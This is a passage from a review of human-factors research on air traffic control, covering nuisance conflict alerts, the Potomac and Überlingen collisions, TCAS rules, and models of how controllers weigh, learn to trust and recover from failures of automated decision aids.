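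Two studies by FAA researchers suggest that many alerts are nuisances, although their figures seem at first to differ. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in en-route centres and 44 per cent in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, were nuisances. The NTSB puts the share at 81 to 87 per cent, based on the analysis of 607 alerts from 22 facilities in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007).

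The gap probably comes from different definitions. The lower figures appear to count only alerts to which no controller responded. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. Adding those late alerts to the unanswered ones gives about 81 per cent for terminal facilities and 87 per cent for en-route centres. If so, most alerts either need no action or arrive after the controller has already acted.

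That suggests one reason why the laboratory and the control room differ. The student pilots were watching a tracking task and needed the alert to draw their attention to the traffic. For controllers, the traffic is the main task, so the alert is a backup. Controllers can also often see why an alert is false. A false alert for an aircraft they have just told to level off is little guide to whether the next alert will be true. The errors in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, by contrast, were random. A controller who ignores a true alert also risks a collision rather than a poor score.

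But the same habit of acting early weakens the field study as a test. The alert matters most when the controller has overlooked a conflict, and radar data contain few such cases if controllers usually see conflicts first. When an aircraft turns promptly after an alert, the controller may have planned the turn before the alert. The data also don't show whether a controller checked and dismissed an alert or never noticed it, since neither changes an aircraft's path. With only five facilities to compare, the study could easily have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect. It is good evidence that controllers can work safely with an alert that is wrong half the time, but weaker evidence that false alerts don't impair their response to the rare conflicts they have overlooked.

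In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined all 315 conflict alerts that a system covering West African upper airspace produced in 11 months of 2023. Three controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft, but the system failed to match the aircraft's radar position with the position it broadcast, and so treated it as two aircraft very close together. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all.

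Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they looked into an alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen reported a heavier workload. No incident occurred during the period, but this is weak evidence of safety because only two alerts were true and the controllers had other tools that warned them of conflicts earlier. Most of the false alerts, unlike those in the worked example, had nothing to do with the threshold. Correcting the duplicated and phantom tracks would remove 258 of the 313 without making the system miss any real conflicts.

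An airport's layout can also cause constant alerts. At North Las Vegas, two parallel runways lie about 700 feet apart, so aircraft on normal approaches keep setting off the alert. In July 2022, two light aircraft collided there, killing four people, after one lined up with the wrong runway. *NTSB: Wrong-runway lineup probable cause of midair*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, reports that the controller told investigators the alerts were "white noise". The remark fits the cry-wolf effect better than anything in the field study, but it is one person's description after an accident. The NTSB also found that the controller had not monitored the two aircraft after clearing them to land, and that the tower was understaffed and its controllers were exhausted.

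### The alert over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One tower controller was handling the aeroplanes and the helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at a time. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. They said they could see it and asked to keep clear of it visually, and he agreed.

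The conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds passed before he turned to the Army helicopter and the jet. He asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight and, three seconds later, told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Army helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked most of the instruction. The crew again said they had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

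After the midair collision between US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342, the tower's controllers told investigators that conflict alerts were common and often concerned aircraft that were already flying apart. The NTSB found five alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision. The tone and the flashing letters were the same whether two aircraft were on diverging paths or seconds from collision, so the controller had to judge the danger himself. Wilson (2026), the board's lead investigator on human performance, called desensitisation a concern in a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

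The accident is still not a clear case of crying wolf. Six seconds is a short delay for a busy controller. The NTSB cites an experiment in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. The controller also recalled noticing the conflict in his own scan, and what he said was a larger problem than the delay.

In such a situation, US rules call for a safety alert, which gives the pilots the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, tells them to turn, climb or descend immediately. The board concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have let that crew avoid the collision, according to its chairwoman's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The board suggested that the controller asked a question instead because a question takes less thought under a heavy workload.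 He also expected the helicopter to stay clear, because its crew had said that they could see the jet. A log of his compliance would record the question as a prompt response to a true alert.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the alert reflect the severity of the conflict, perhaps with different colours or sounds. It expects this to reduce controllers' mental effort and speed up their responses to the worst conflicts. The idea is sensible, but similar designs have not always helped. Wickens and Colcombe's three-level alert, which showed how sure the system was of a conflict, brought no general benefit and sometimes slowed the pilots or worsened their tracking. An alert that showed how soon two aircraft would collide might work better, but somebody should test it on busy tower controllers before relying on it.

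Even a perfect alert would have addressed only a small part of what went wrong. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) emphasizes airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. A helicopter following its route along the river's eastern shore at the maximum permitted height would pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on the runway in use.

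### Whom to obey

Airliners carry a last-minute collision warning system, the *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), which can contradict the controller. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works independently of the ground. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed command such as "climb" or "descend", usually about 25 seconds or less before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In most places, controllers learn of an advisory only when a pilot reports it.

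On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided over Japan with 677 people on board. Both crews received correct TCAS advisories (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). The controller had told the 747 to descend, and its captain kept descending although the advisory was to climb. The DC-10 was also descending, as its own advisory required.

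Seventeen months later, the same pattern led to a collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen in southern Germany. Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo flight and a Tupolev airliner, both under the control of Zurich, were approaching each other at right angles. Both had been at 36,000 feet for more than five minutes. One controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice the company's management had tolerated for years. He was also guiding another airliner towards Friedrichshafen on a different frequency.

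The ground alert was no help. The radar system was running in a fallback mode that did not display visual conflict alerts, and when an audible one sounded about half a minute before the collision, the controller did not notice it. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the radar data:

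| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 38 | The Tupolev crew begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing crew obeys, and the Tupolev crew keeps descending |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. The Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
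| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A member of the Tupolev crew twice pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but another said that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had told them to descend seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and they had already begun descending when it came. He then repeated his instruction with some urgency, and told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The crew had reason to think that he could see the whole situation, but he had no way of knowing what TCAS had just commanded.

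Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the descending Tupolev. According to a statement that Switzerland added to the report, simulations showed that the first TCAS commands would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The collision happened because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Each crew was following a legitimate instruction, but neither could judge whether that was safe without knowing what the other crew would do.

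The BFU concluded that the immediate causes were the controller noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev crew descending against the advisory. It also blamed the aviation system for never settling which command should prevail. The rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright notes that US regulations already directed pilots to follow the advisory, while international rules did not yet address a disagreement with the controller. He thinks it is unfair to put the blame squarely on the Russian pilots. Russia argued in its statement that the contradictory instructions and the wrong traffic information had made it harder to decide correctly. It added that the Boeing crew, who were on the same frequency, could have heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend.

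International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even if the controller has told them something else, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only exception is when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the encounter is over. Slides from the NTSB (2026) on the Washington accident confirm that US guidance is the same.

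The rule that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller would make no sense for conflict alerts, most of which need no response. A resolution advisory leaves no time for investigation, and it already contains the solution. More importantly, it is coordinated with an advisory to the other aircraft, so a pilot who overrules it on good grounds may still fly into an aircraft whose crew has obeyed. The rule is valuable partly because it makes each crew predictable to the other, so it holds even when the controller's plan was better.

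Pilots still respond in different ways despite the rule. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, reported in December 2017 that pilots followed advisories inaccurately in about 25 per cent of cases. Inaccurate responses include climbing as instructed but too gently or too sharply, so the figure does not measure how often pilots disobeyed.

Controllers can still interfere with TCAS advisories unintentionally. Near Fribourg in Switzerland in 2011, an airliner and a business jet both began to follow their advisories. Nine seconds later, a controller told the business jet to descend, although another control centre had cleared it to climb. Its crew complied, and the two aircraft came within about 100 feet of each other. Some countries now send advisories to the controller's display automatically. Controllers can also reduce the risk by responding to a conflict alert with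 a turn, which cannot contradict TCAS because TCAS commands only climbs and descents.

Pilots get little practice with real advisories. Short- and medium-haul aircraft receive one about every 1,000 flight hours, or roughly one a year for most pilots, and long-haul aircraft receive one about every 3,000 hours. Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre, so the response no longer depends on a surprised pilot choosing the right command and following it accurately.

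## How does an agent's advice enter a controller's decision?

A log of accepted advice does not show whether the controller examined the aircraft or only read the agent's verdict.

Psychologists try to tell such cases apart by fitting *evidence-accumulation models* to people's answers and response times. The models assume that people gather noisy information until they have enough to act on. An early answer depends more on chance, because the noise has had less time to average out.

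### A race between two answers

The version that researchers have applied to conflict detection is called the *linear ballistic accumulator*. It keeps a separate running total of evidence for each possible answer, in this case "conflict" and "no conflict". Both totals rise steadily, and whichever reaches its threshold first becomes the answer. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, set out its parameters:

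- The *starting point* is the evidence an answer has before the person looks at the pair. It varies at random between zero and an upper limit, *A*.
- The *accumulation rate* is how fast the evidence builds up. Each answer has an average rate, *v*, and the actual rate varies around it from one decision to the next with a standard deviation of *sv*.
- The *threshold*, *b*, is the amount of evidence needed to answer.
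- The *non-decision time*, *t₀*, covers taking in the display and pressing the key.

An answer's total response time is therefore t₀ + (b − starting point) / rate.

For example, suppose two aircraft are in conflict, both answers start at 20 units, and the threshold is 100. If "conflict" gains 50 units a second and "no conflict" gains 30, "conflict" reaches the threshold after 1.6 seconds, while "no conflict" would have needed 2.7. With a non-decision time of 0.4 seconds, the person correctly answers "conflict" after 2.0 seconds. For another, similar pair, the rates might be 38 for "conflict" and 45 for "no conflict", and the person would wrongly answer "no conflict" after about 2.2 seconds. If the rates vary around means of 50 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 11.5, the person answers correctly about 89 per cent of the time.

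*Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) explains what the parameters would mean for a controller. Rates fall when a pair is hard to judge or when other work takes up the controller's attention. Thresholds represent caution. A controller short of time may lower both thresholds but lower the one for "conflict" further, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a conflict. Distinguishing rates from thresholds can help identify the right remedy, such as redesigning a confusing display, training a controller who uses a poor strategy, or giving an overloaded controller less work.

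### Where advice could act

In a model that Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, people require less evidence to choose the answer that an aid recommends. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people do adjust this way, but by less than would be best. In a race model, the advice would lower the threshold for the recommended answer or, equivalently, give that answer a head start.

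Advice could instead change the rate at which evidence accumulates, by speeding it up for the recommended answer (*excitation*) or slowing it down for the other answer (*inhibition*). Excitation strong enough to produce the response without any evidence from the aircraft is called *triggering*.

The table applies these accounts to the example, using either a head start of 20 units or a change of 10 units per second in one rate. It shows how long a correct answer takes at the average rates and what share of answers are correct.

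| Effect of the advice | Aid rightly says "conflict" | Aid wrongly says "no conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 seconds, 89% | 2.0 seconds, 89% |
| Head start for the recommended answer | 1.6 seconds, 97% | 2.0 seconds, 70% |
| Faster evidence for the recommended answer | 1.7 seconds, 97% | 2.0 seconds, 73% |
| Slower evidence for the other answer | 2.0 seconds, 97% | 2.4 seconds, 73% |

Response times distinguish the accounts much better than accuracy does, because only under the inhibition account are people slower when they resist wrong advice but no faster when the advice is right.

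Inhibition is also safer in one respect. It only takes evidence away, so it cannot produce an answer unless the person gets some information from the aircraft. With excitation, advice alone could produce an answer by raising its evidence from 20 to 100. This would take eight seconds at 10 units a second, but only 1.6 seconds at 50 units a second, and the person might then answer before making much use of the display.

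### What advice did in the experiment

Strickland and colleagues fitted this model to the experiment described earlier, in which people judged whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, with and without a 90 per cent reliable aid. Each pair flew level at 37,000 feet on crossing paths, two to three and a half minutes from their closest point. Participants had eight seconds to answer, and the aid's advice appeared beneath each aircraft's label. Conflicting pairs would pass within 1.5 miles of each other and safe pairs 8.5 to 10 miles apart, so none was borderline. The researchers matched the pairs that the aid got wrong with equivalent pairs in the unaided blocks, so that harder geometry could not explain the errors.

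As expected from inhibition, correct advice made participants more accurate but no faster, while wrong advice made them less accurate and slowed their correct answers by about half a second.

In the fitted model, too, most of the effect came from evidence accumulating more slowly for the answer that the aid had not recommended. Estimates of this inhibition were 10 to 13 times their standard deviation, while those of excitation were only two to three times theirs. Thresholds barely differed between the aided and unaided blocks, and the results did not support a variant of the model in which the advice moved the thresholds.

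The aid was therefore mostly an adviser, and participants still needed to look at the aircraft. Even so, wrong advice more than doubled their error rate, although every pair was clear-cut. Participants who were helped more by right advice also tended to be harmed more by wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. This may be partly because people who are nearly perfect without an aid have little to gain from it and little reason to heed it. But it also suggests that participants differed more in how much weight they gave to advice in general than in how well they could tell good advice from bad.

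The aid did not save time either. Because nine in ten recommendations were right, correct answers took about 2.1 seconds on average with the aid and 2.0 without it. A half-second delay after wrong advice matters little to a controller who has found a conflict ten minutes ahead, much less than the loss of accuracy.

The instructions, which stressed that the aid could fail, and the heavy penalty for wrongly following it may both have encouraged this cautious use of advice. Strickland and colleagues accept that people might use advice differently if the penalty for following a bad recommendation were small.

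### What a good fit can show

The model reproduced both the participants' accuracy and the full spread of their response times, which is a demanding test. This match is strong evidence against pure triggering, under which people would have followed nearly all of the wrong advice, but it does not show that people's minds work as the model describes.

Participants might, for example, have judged each pair first, then read the label and looked again if it differed from their judgment. Correct advice would then add almost no time, while wrong advice would delay correct answers and lead some participants to change them. The results would look much like inhibition, even though this process has two stages and the model has a single, uninterrupted build-up of evidence.

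Boag and colleagues report that standard models closely fitted decisions that took 2 to 10 seconds on average, and also fitted simulated decisions deliberately generated to break the models' assumption of a single build-up of evidence. They take this as a sign that the models remain useful for slower, more realistic tasks. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much a display or a second task affects people. But because the models fit both kinds of decision, a close fit cannot show which kind occurred. Eye-tracking could help distinguish them, as could showing the advice a second after the aircraft.

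The two accounts have the same implication for safety, because in both of them people examine the aircraft, but they would have different implications for design. If people look again when an aid disagrees with them, it might be worth showing the advice only after they have formed a view. The inhibition account gives no such reason to delay the advice.

### When an aid stops being an adviser

*Automated decision aids* (2023), a follow-up that also used conflict detection, compared an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time with one that was right 95 per cent of the time. Participants treated the 75 per cent aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95 per cent aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, so excitation played a larger part. The more reliable aid had a greater effect on their choices and response times, and they trusted it more. People who drew more evidence directly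 from the advice also tended to report more trust.

In their guide, Strickland and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. That would be sensible, since advice from a more accurate source deserves more weight. But improving an agent may also weaken the check on it, because users will be more inclined to let each error through, even though the agent will make fewer of them.

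The experiments do not show exactly when this happens. They tested reliability levels of 75, 90 and 95 per cent, and the top two are too close together to locate a switch, if there is one. Excitation also varies in degree, so some excitation does not mean that people answered without looking at the aircraft.

Evidence from a simpler task suggests that people can use the same aid very differently. Liang, Donkin and Newell (2021), in *Is it auto or manual?*, had people judge the direction of moving dots with an aid that they were told was right 70 per cent of the time. Without it, people were right about 95 per cent of the time on easy trials and 55 per cent on hard ones. Response times pointed to at least two groups, which an average across participants would hide. Some participants agreed with the aid quickly, as though it were a better guess than their own, while others worked to combine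 its recommendation with what they saw. So some people will let even a moderately accurate aid decide, especially when they can see little for themselves.

Doing another task at the same time may also change how people use advice. In the 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged conflicts with and without an aid. In some blocks, participants also had to remember to give a special response to aircraft with certain call signs. Excitation was smaller in those blocks. This makes sense because an aid that hurried people into answering "conflict" or "no conflict" could make them answer before they noticed the call sign.

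The same reanalysis gives a reason for caution about inhibition. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare the data's support for an effect with their support for no effect. In the blocks with the memory task, the Bayes factor for inhibition was about 547, which is very strong evidence. In the blocks without it, which most resemble the original experiment, the factor was almost exactly 1, so the data supported both possibilities about equally, though another statistic from the same analysis pointed to inhibition. There was no convincing excitation in either kind of block. The contrast between advising and triggering is a useful way to describe how people use aids, but evidence for a general rule about when they switch is still limited.

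### Learning how reliable an aid is

If people give more weight to better aids, they must have some idea of how good an aid is. Controllers may hear a figure for an agent's reliability in training, but that reliability can change with the weather, the traffic or a software update.

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each decision, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90 to 30 per cent.

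A simple account of learning, the *delta rule*, says that people adjust their estimate by a fixed fraction of their latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that fitted best overall, in seven of the eight conditions, runs a slow and a fast version of this rule side by side. In this model, people normally rely on the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ by enough.

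In one condition, the average learning rates were about 0.03 and 0.35, and the switch came at a gap of about 0.31. Suppose someone with those settings believes that an aid is 90 per cent reliable:

| What the aid does | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | The person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Makes another error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
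| Is right | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

One error barely lowers a person's trust in an aid, but two in a row lower it sharply, and one success restores it. This reaction is useful if errors cluster because something has broken. If errors are random, though, an aid that is 90 per cent reliable will sometimes make two in a row, and the person will briefly distrust it even though its reliability has not changed.

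Many participants did not learn in this way. For 83 per cent of participants, one of the models clearly fitted best, but it was the two-speed model for only 17 to 48 per cent of these, depending on the condition. When reliability dipped briefly from 90 to 70 per cent, a model with no learning fitted 47 per cent of them best. Some of these people may not have tried to keep track of reliability.

Smaller changes are hard for anyone to detect. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids whose reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 per cent without warning. It tracks their reports of a change over 100 trials. An aid whose reliability falls from 90 to 85 per cent will make about 15 errors in 100 cases instead of 10. But an unchanged aid has a 7 per cent chance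 of making 15 or more, so even a perfect record of those cases would leave some doubt about whether reliability had fallen.

Controllers usually get worse feedback on an agent's accuracy than the students in Strickland and colleagues' study, who learned the correct answer every time. When a controller turns an aircraft after an alert, they can no longer see whether the pair would have come too close. They can still learn from obviously false alerts and from conflicts that the agent misses, but these are a biased sample. Strickland and colleagues also modelled what the students believed about the aid, not whether they took its advice. A complete account would have to combine the learning with the race between answers.

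### From two-second judgements to a controller's shift

All of these models need tasks that meet certain assumptions, which Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025) list in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*. Each decision should end in one response from a fixed set, the evidence should stay constant while the person decides, and the person's caution should not change during a decision or drift from one trial to the next. Breaking these assumptions can bias the models' estimates.

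Laboratory conflict-detection tasks meet them fairly well. An aircraft flying at 500 knots moves less than 0.3 miles in two seconds, so the picture hardly changes before the participant answers. At work, however, a controller may notice the same pair, decide that it can wait, deal with two radio calls and look again a minute later. By then the aircraft are closer, their paths are easier to predict, and there is less time left to act. Both the evidence and how much of it the controller requires before deciding may have changed. Extended models can represent such changes, but they take far more computing, and their parameters are hard to estimate without tightly controlled data.

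Participants also didn't have to choose which aircraft to compare, because the experiment put two on the screen and asked about them. A controller with 20 aircraft has to decide which pairs need attention. Strickland and colleagues point out that advice could help much more there, because an aid that reliably directs attention to the right pairs would probably save time. Advice could also do harm that the experiment could not detect, if controllers looked less often at pairs the agent had not marked.

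The findings apply best when a controller is already looking at a pair of aircraft and the agent gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether they conflict. They apply much less to advisories, which have more than one alternative. A recommended left turn competes with right turns, level changes, speed changes and waiting, some of which the controller may not have thought of yet. The advisory might make those alternatives seem weaker, or it might stop the controller from looking for them. The standard models cannot distinguish these two effects because they need a fixed list of options before the decision process begins.

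## What happens when the automation fails and the controller must step in?

An agent that solves conflicts by itself will sometimes miss one. The controller then has no advice to weigh and often no sign that anything is wrong. They have to notice the conflict, work out a solution and issue an instruction in whatever time is left. Researchers call it a *return to manual* when an operator takes over a task that the automation has failed to do.

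People who have been supervising automation may take over less effectively than people who have been doing the work themselves. Engineers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The usual explanation is that controllers who solve conflicts by hand learn where the aircraft are and what each will do next, because they keep comparing levels, projecting flight paths and choosing instructions. When software chooses the instructions, controllers have less reason to take all this in, and their *situation awareness*, meaning their grasp of the current traffic and how it will develop, gets weaker. If the software then misses a conflict, they notice it later or not at all.

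In the example of the two airliners on crossing routes, a controller who turned the faster one behind the slower one knows that the faster one is off its route and will have to go back. If an agent made the turn and then overlooked a third aircraft on the new heading, the controller might first have to work out why the airliner was there.

Any of the three steps might not happen. Automation frees time, which a controller could use to watch the traffic more closely. More checking also doesn't guarantee better awareness. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids for a supervisory control task and identified three ways people come to follow a wrong aid: they don't finish checking, they see the contrary information but discount it, or they look at it without taking it in. Telling controllers to check more would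 help only with the first.

### Early tests

In the 1980s the FAA planned to automate en-route control in stages, and its researchers worried that controllers would become passive monitors. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested this on 40 students. Each watched 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours, looking for pairs at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an alert that pointed out these pairs, and the researchers warned them that it would miss a few. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

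They expected the students with alerts to grow dependent on them and to do worse on the two missed pairs, especially the later one. But the students with alerts found 35 of their 40 missed pairs, and the students without alerts found 36 of the same 40. The average detection times, in seconds, were:

| | Pair missed early in the session | Pair missed near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Students with alerts | 28.2 | 26.0 |
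| Students without alerts | 14.1 | 23.9 |

Only the early difference was statistically significant. It disappeared mainly because the students without alerts slowed down as they tired, while those with alerts hardly changed. When the alert did work, the students who had it found the pair in about 7 seconds. The unaided students took about 25 seconds on average over the session.

These students evidently kept watching a dependable machine, so the experiment bears on claims that people inevitably stop. But with 20 students in each group, the results are compatible with anything from about 16 percentage points fewer detections with the alert to 11 points more. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students were motivated to keep looking for two hours because they knew their job was to back up the computer. They doubted that the result would carry over to systems that almost never fail,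 and called for long field studies or highly realistic simulations.

Experiments published in 2005 tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about separation. A conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and lowered their mental workload as long as it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with it. This result shows the out-of-the-loop pattern in professionals, but only for a single conflict.

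### Do the costs rise with the degree of automation?

If failures are harder to handle because controllers are less involved, automating more of their work should make the problem worse. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but worsen performance after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies.

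The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each study from least to most automated, then ranked the results, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. A correlation of +1 would mean the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 would mean it fell with every step.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
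| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The results for awareness and workload were close to the usual threshold for significance, one on each side, and two of the 11 studies of awareness found that it improved with more automation. The method also records only the direction of an effect, so a system that delayed people by two seconds counts as much as one that made them miss twice as many failures, if both differences were significant. A designer therefore can't use the correlations to estimate how many more conflicts controllers would miss.

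The ranking leaves out a lot, as the study of professional controllers shows. The meta-analysis recorded that study as finding no effect on performance, either in routine operation or after a failure, although the researchers had reported that the reliable aid helped controllers and the inaccurate one hindered them.

The best-known conclusion of the meta-analysis is that people perform worse after a failure when the automation had been recommending or taking action than when it had only been analysing information. Among studies that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember what they have worked out for themselves better than what they have only been shown, so choosing an action keeps them aware of the situation. This would favour agents that inform controllers and leave the decisions to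 them. However, the results listed for the individual studies imply that the −0.90 is an average of only two, one of them by Manzey and colleagues and both from the same Berlin group. The conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis, but this is too little evidence to base a design rule on.

More automation could still be safer even if the lumberjack effect is strong. The share of conflicts that go unsolved equals the share that the automation misses multiplied by the share of those that the controller also misses. If an agent misses 1 conflict in 100 and controllers miss a tenth of those, 1 conflict in 1,000 goes unsolved. If a better agent misses 1 in 1,000 and controllers miss half of those, only 1 in 2,000 goes unsolved. But giving an agent more authority does not improve its detection. If the first agent began to act by itself, still missed 1 conflict in 100, and controllers now missed half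 of those, 1 conflict in 200 would go unsolved.

### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Most of the 18 studies used students and simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data can support design decisions in complex work. They then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They found neither the expected reduction in workload nor the expected decline in performance when something failed.

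Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, rather than in the automation. The automation, a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures, kept working throughout. An aid that still works may well help people deal with a faulty valve, and a more capable aid may help more. The equivalent in air traffic control would be to test how controllers handle an aircraft with engine trouble while their conflict detector is working perfectly.

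They also object that the experiment measured awareness by asking crews which of the plant's readings were important, not what the current values were. A controller can know that altitude matters without knowing that a particular aircraft is at 36,000 feet. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems with higher automation.

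Within its limits, the objection about the valve seems decisive to me, because an experiment in which the aid never fails cannot show how people cope when it does. But the reply adds no evidence that professionals suffer from the effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies of real operators existed when they did the meta-analysis. They treat its relevance to complex work as an open question.

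### Highlighting conflicts or solving them

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made the automation fail during simulated air traffic control. They trained 204 students to accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off and prevent conflicts. Each student then worked through three half-hour scenarios, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. The scenarios included 30 conflicts in all, and another 18 pairs of aircraft that came close without breaching the separation minimum.

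Half of the students had a *highlighter*, which coloured every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths. It marked near misses as well as conflicts, so the students still had to judge each pair and act. The other half had a *solver*, which prevented conflicts by itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and recorded each move in a log. Both aids failed on the same six conflicts, two in each scenario. The highlighter did not mark those pairs, the solver did not separate them, and neither gave a warning.

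Students with the solver took 12.1 seconds longer on average to step in, but were not significantly less likely to do so. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The delay would hardly matter ten minutes before two aircraft were due to meet, but at Überlingen the controller's first instruction came only 43 seconds before the collision.

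The delay fits the out-of-the-loop explanation, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and other explanations are possible. The highlighter marked 24 conflicts and 18 near misses, so students who used it practised judging pairs throughout the session, while students who used the solver got little practice. Students with the highlighter also intervened more often when there was no conflict. In the race model's terms, they may have had a lower threshold for answering "conflict", which would have made them faster and produced more false alarms even if they knew no more about the traffic than students with the solver.

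### Workload and fatigue before a failure

The simulation paused every three minutes while the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Each failure came about three minutes after one of these pauses, so the researchers could test whether the two previous ratings predicted how a student would respond. They compared each student with the other students and with that student's own average. The second comparison matters more for spotting trouble in advance, because most of the variation in both detection and speed was within individuals.

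Across both aids, students were more likely to miss a failure when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. Each extra point of workload cut the odds of catching the conflict by a factor of 1.75, and each extra point of fatigue by a factor of 1.40. A student who normally caught 80 per cent of such conflicts would catch about 70 per cent with one more point of workload, or about 74 per cent with one more point of fatigue. Students who were more tired than the others also missed more.

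Even among students with the solver, a rise in workload predicted missed conflicts. This fits poorly with one version of the out-of-the-loop explanation, in which automation leaves people with so little to do that their attention drifts. Boredom may need more than 90 minutes, or a quieter sector, to affect performance. The engagement results gave the explanation some support. Among students with the solver, those who felt more engaged stepped in faster, by 3.4 seconds per point of engagement.

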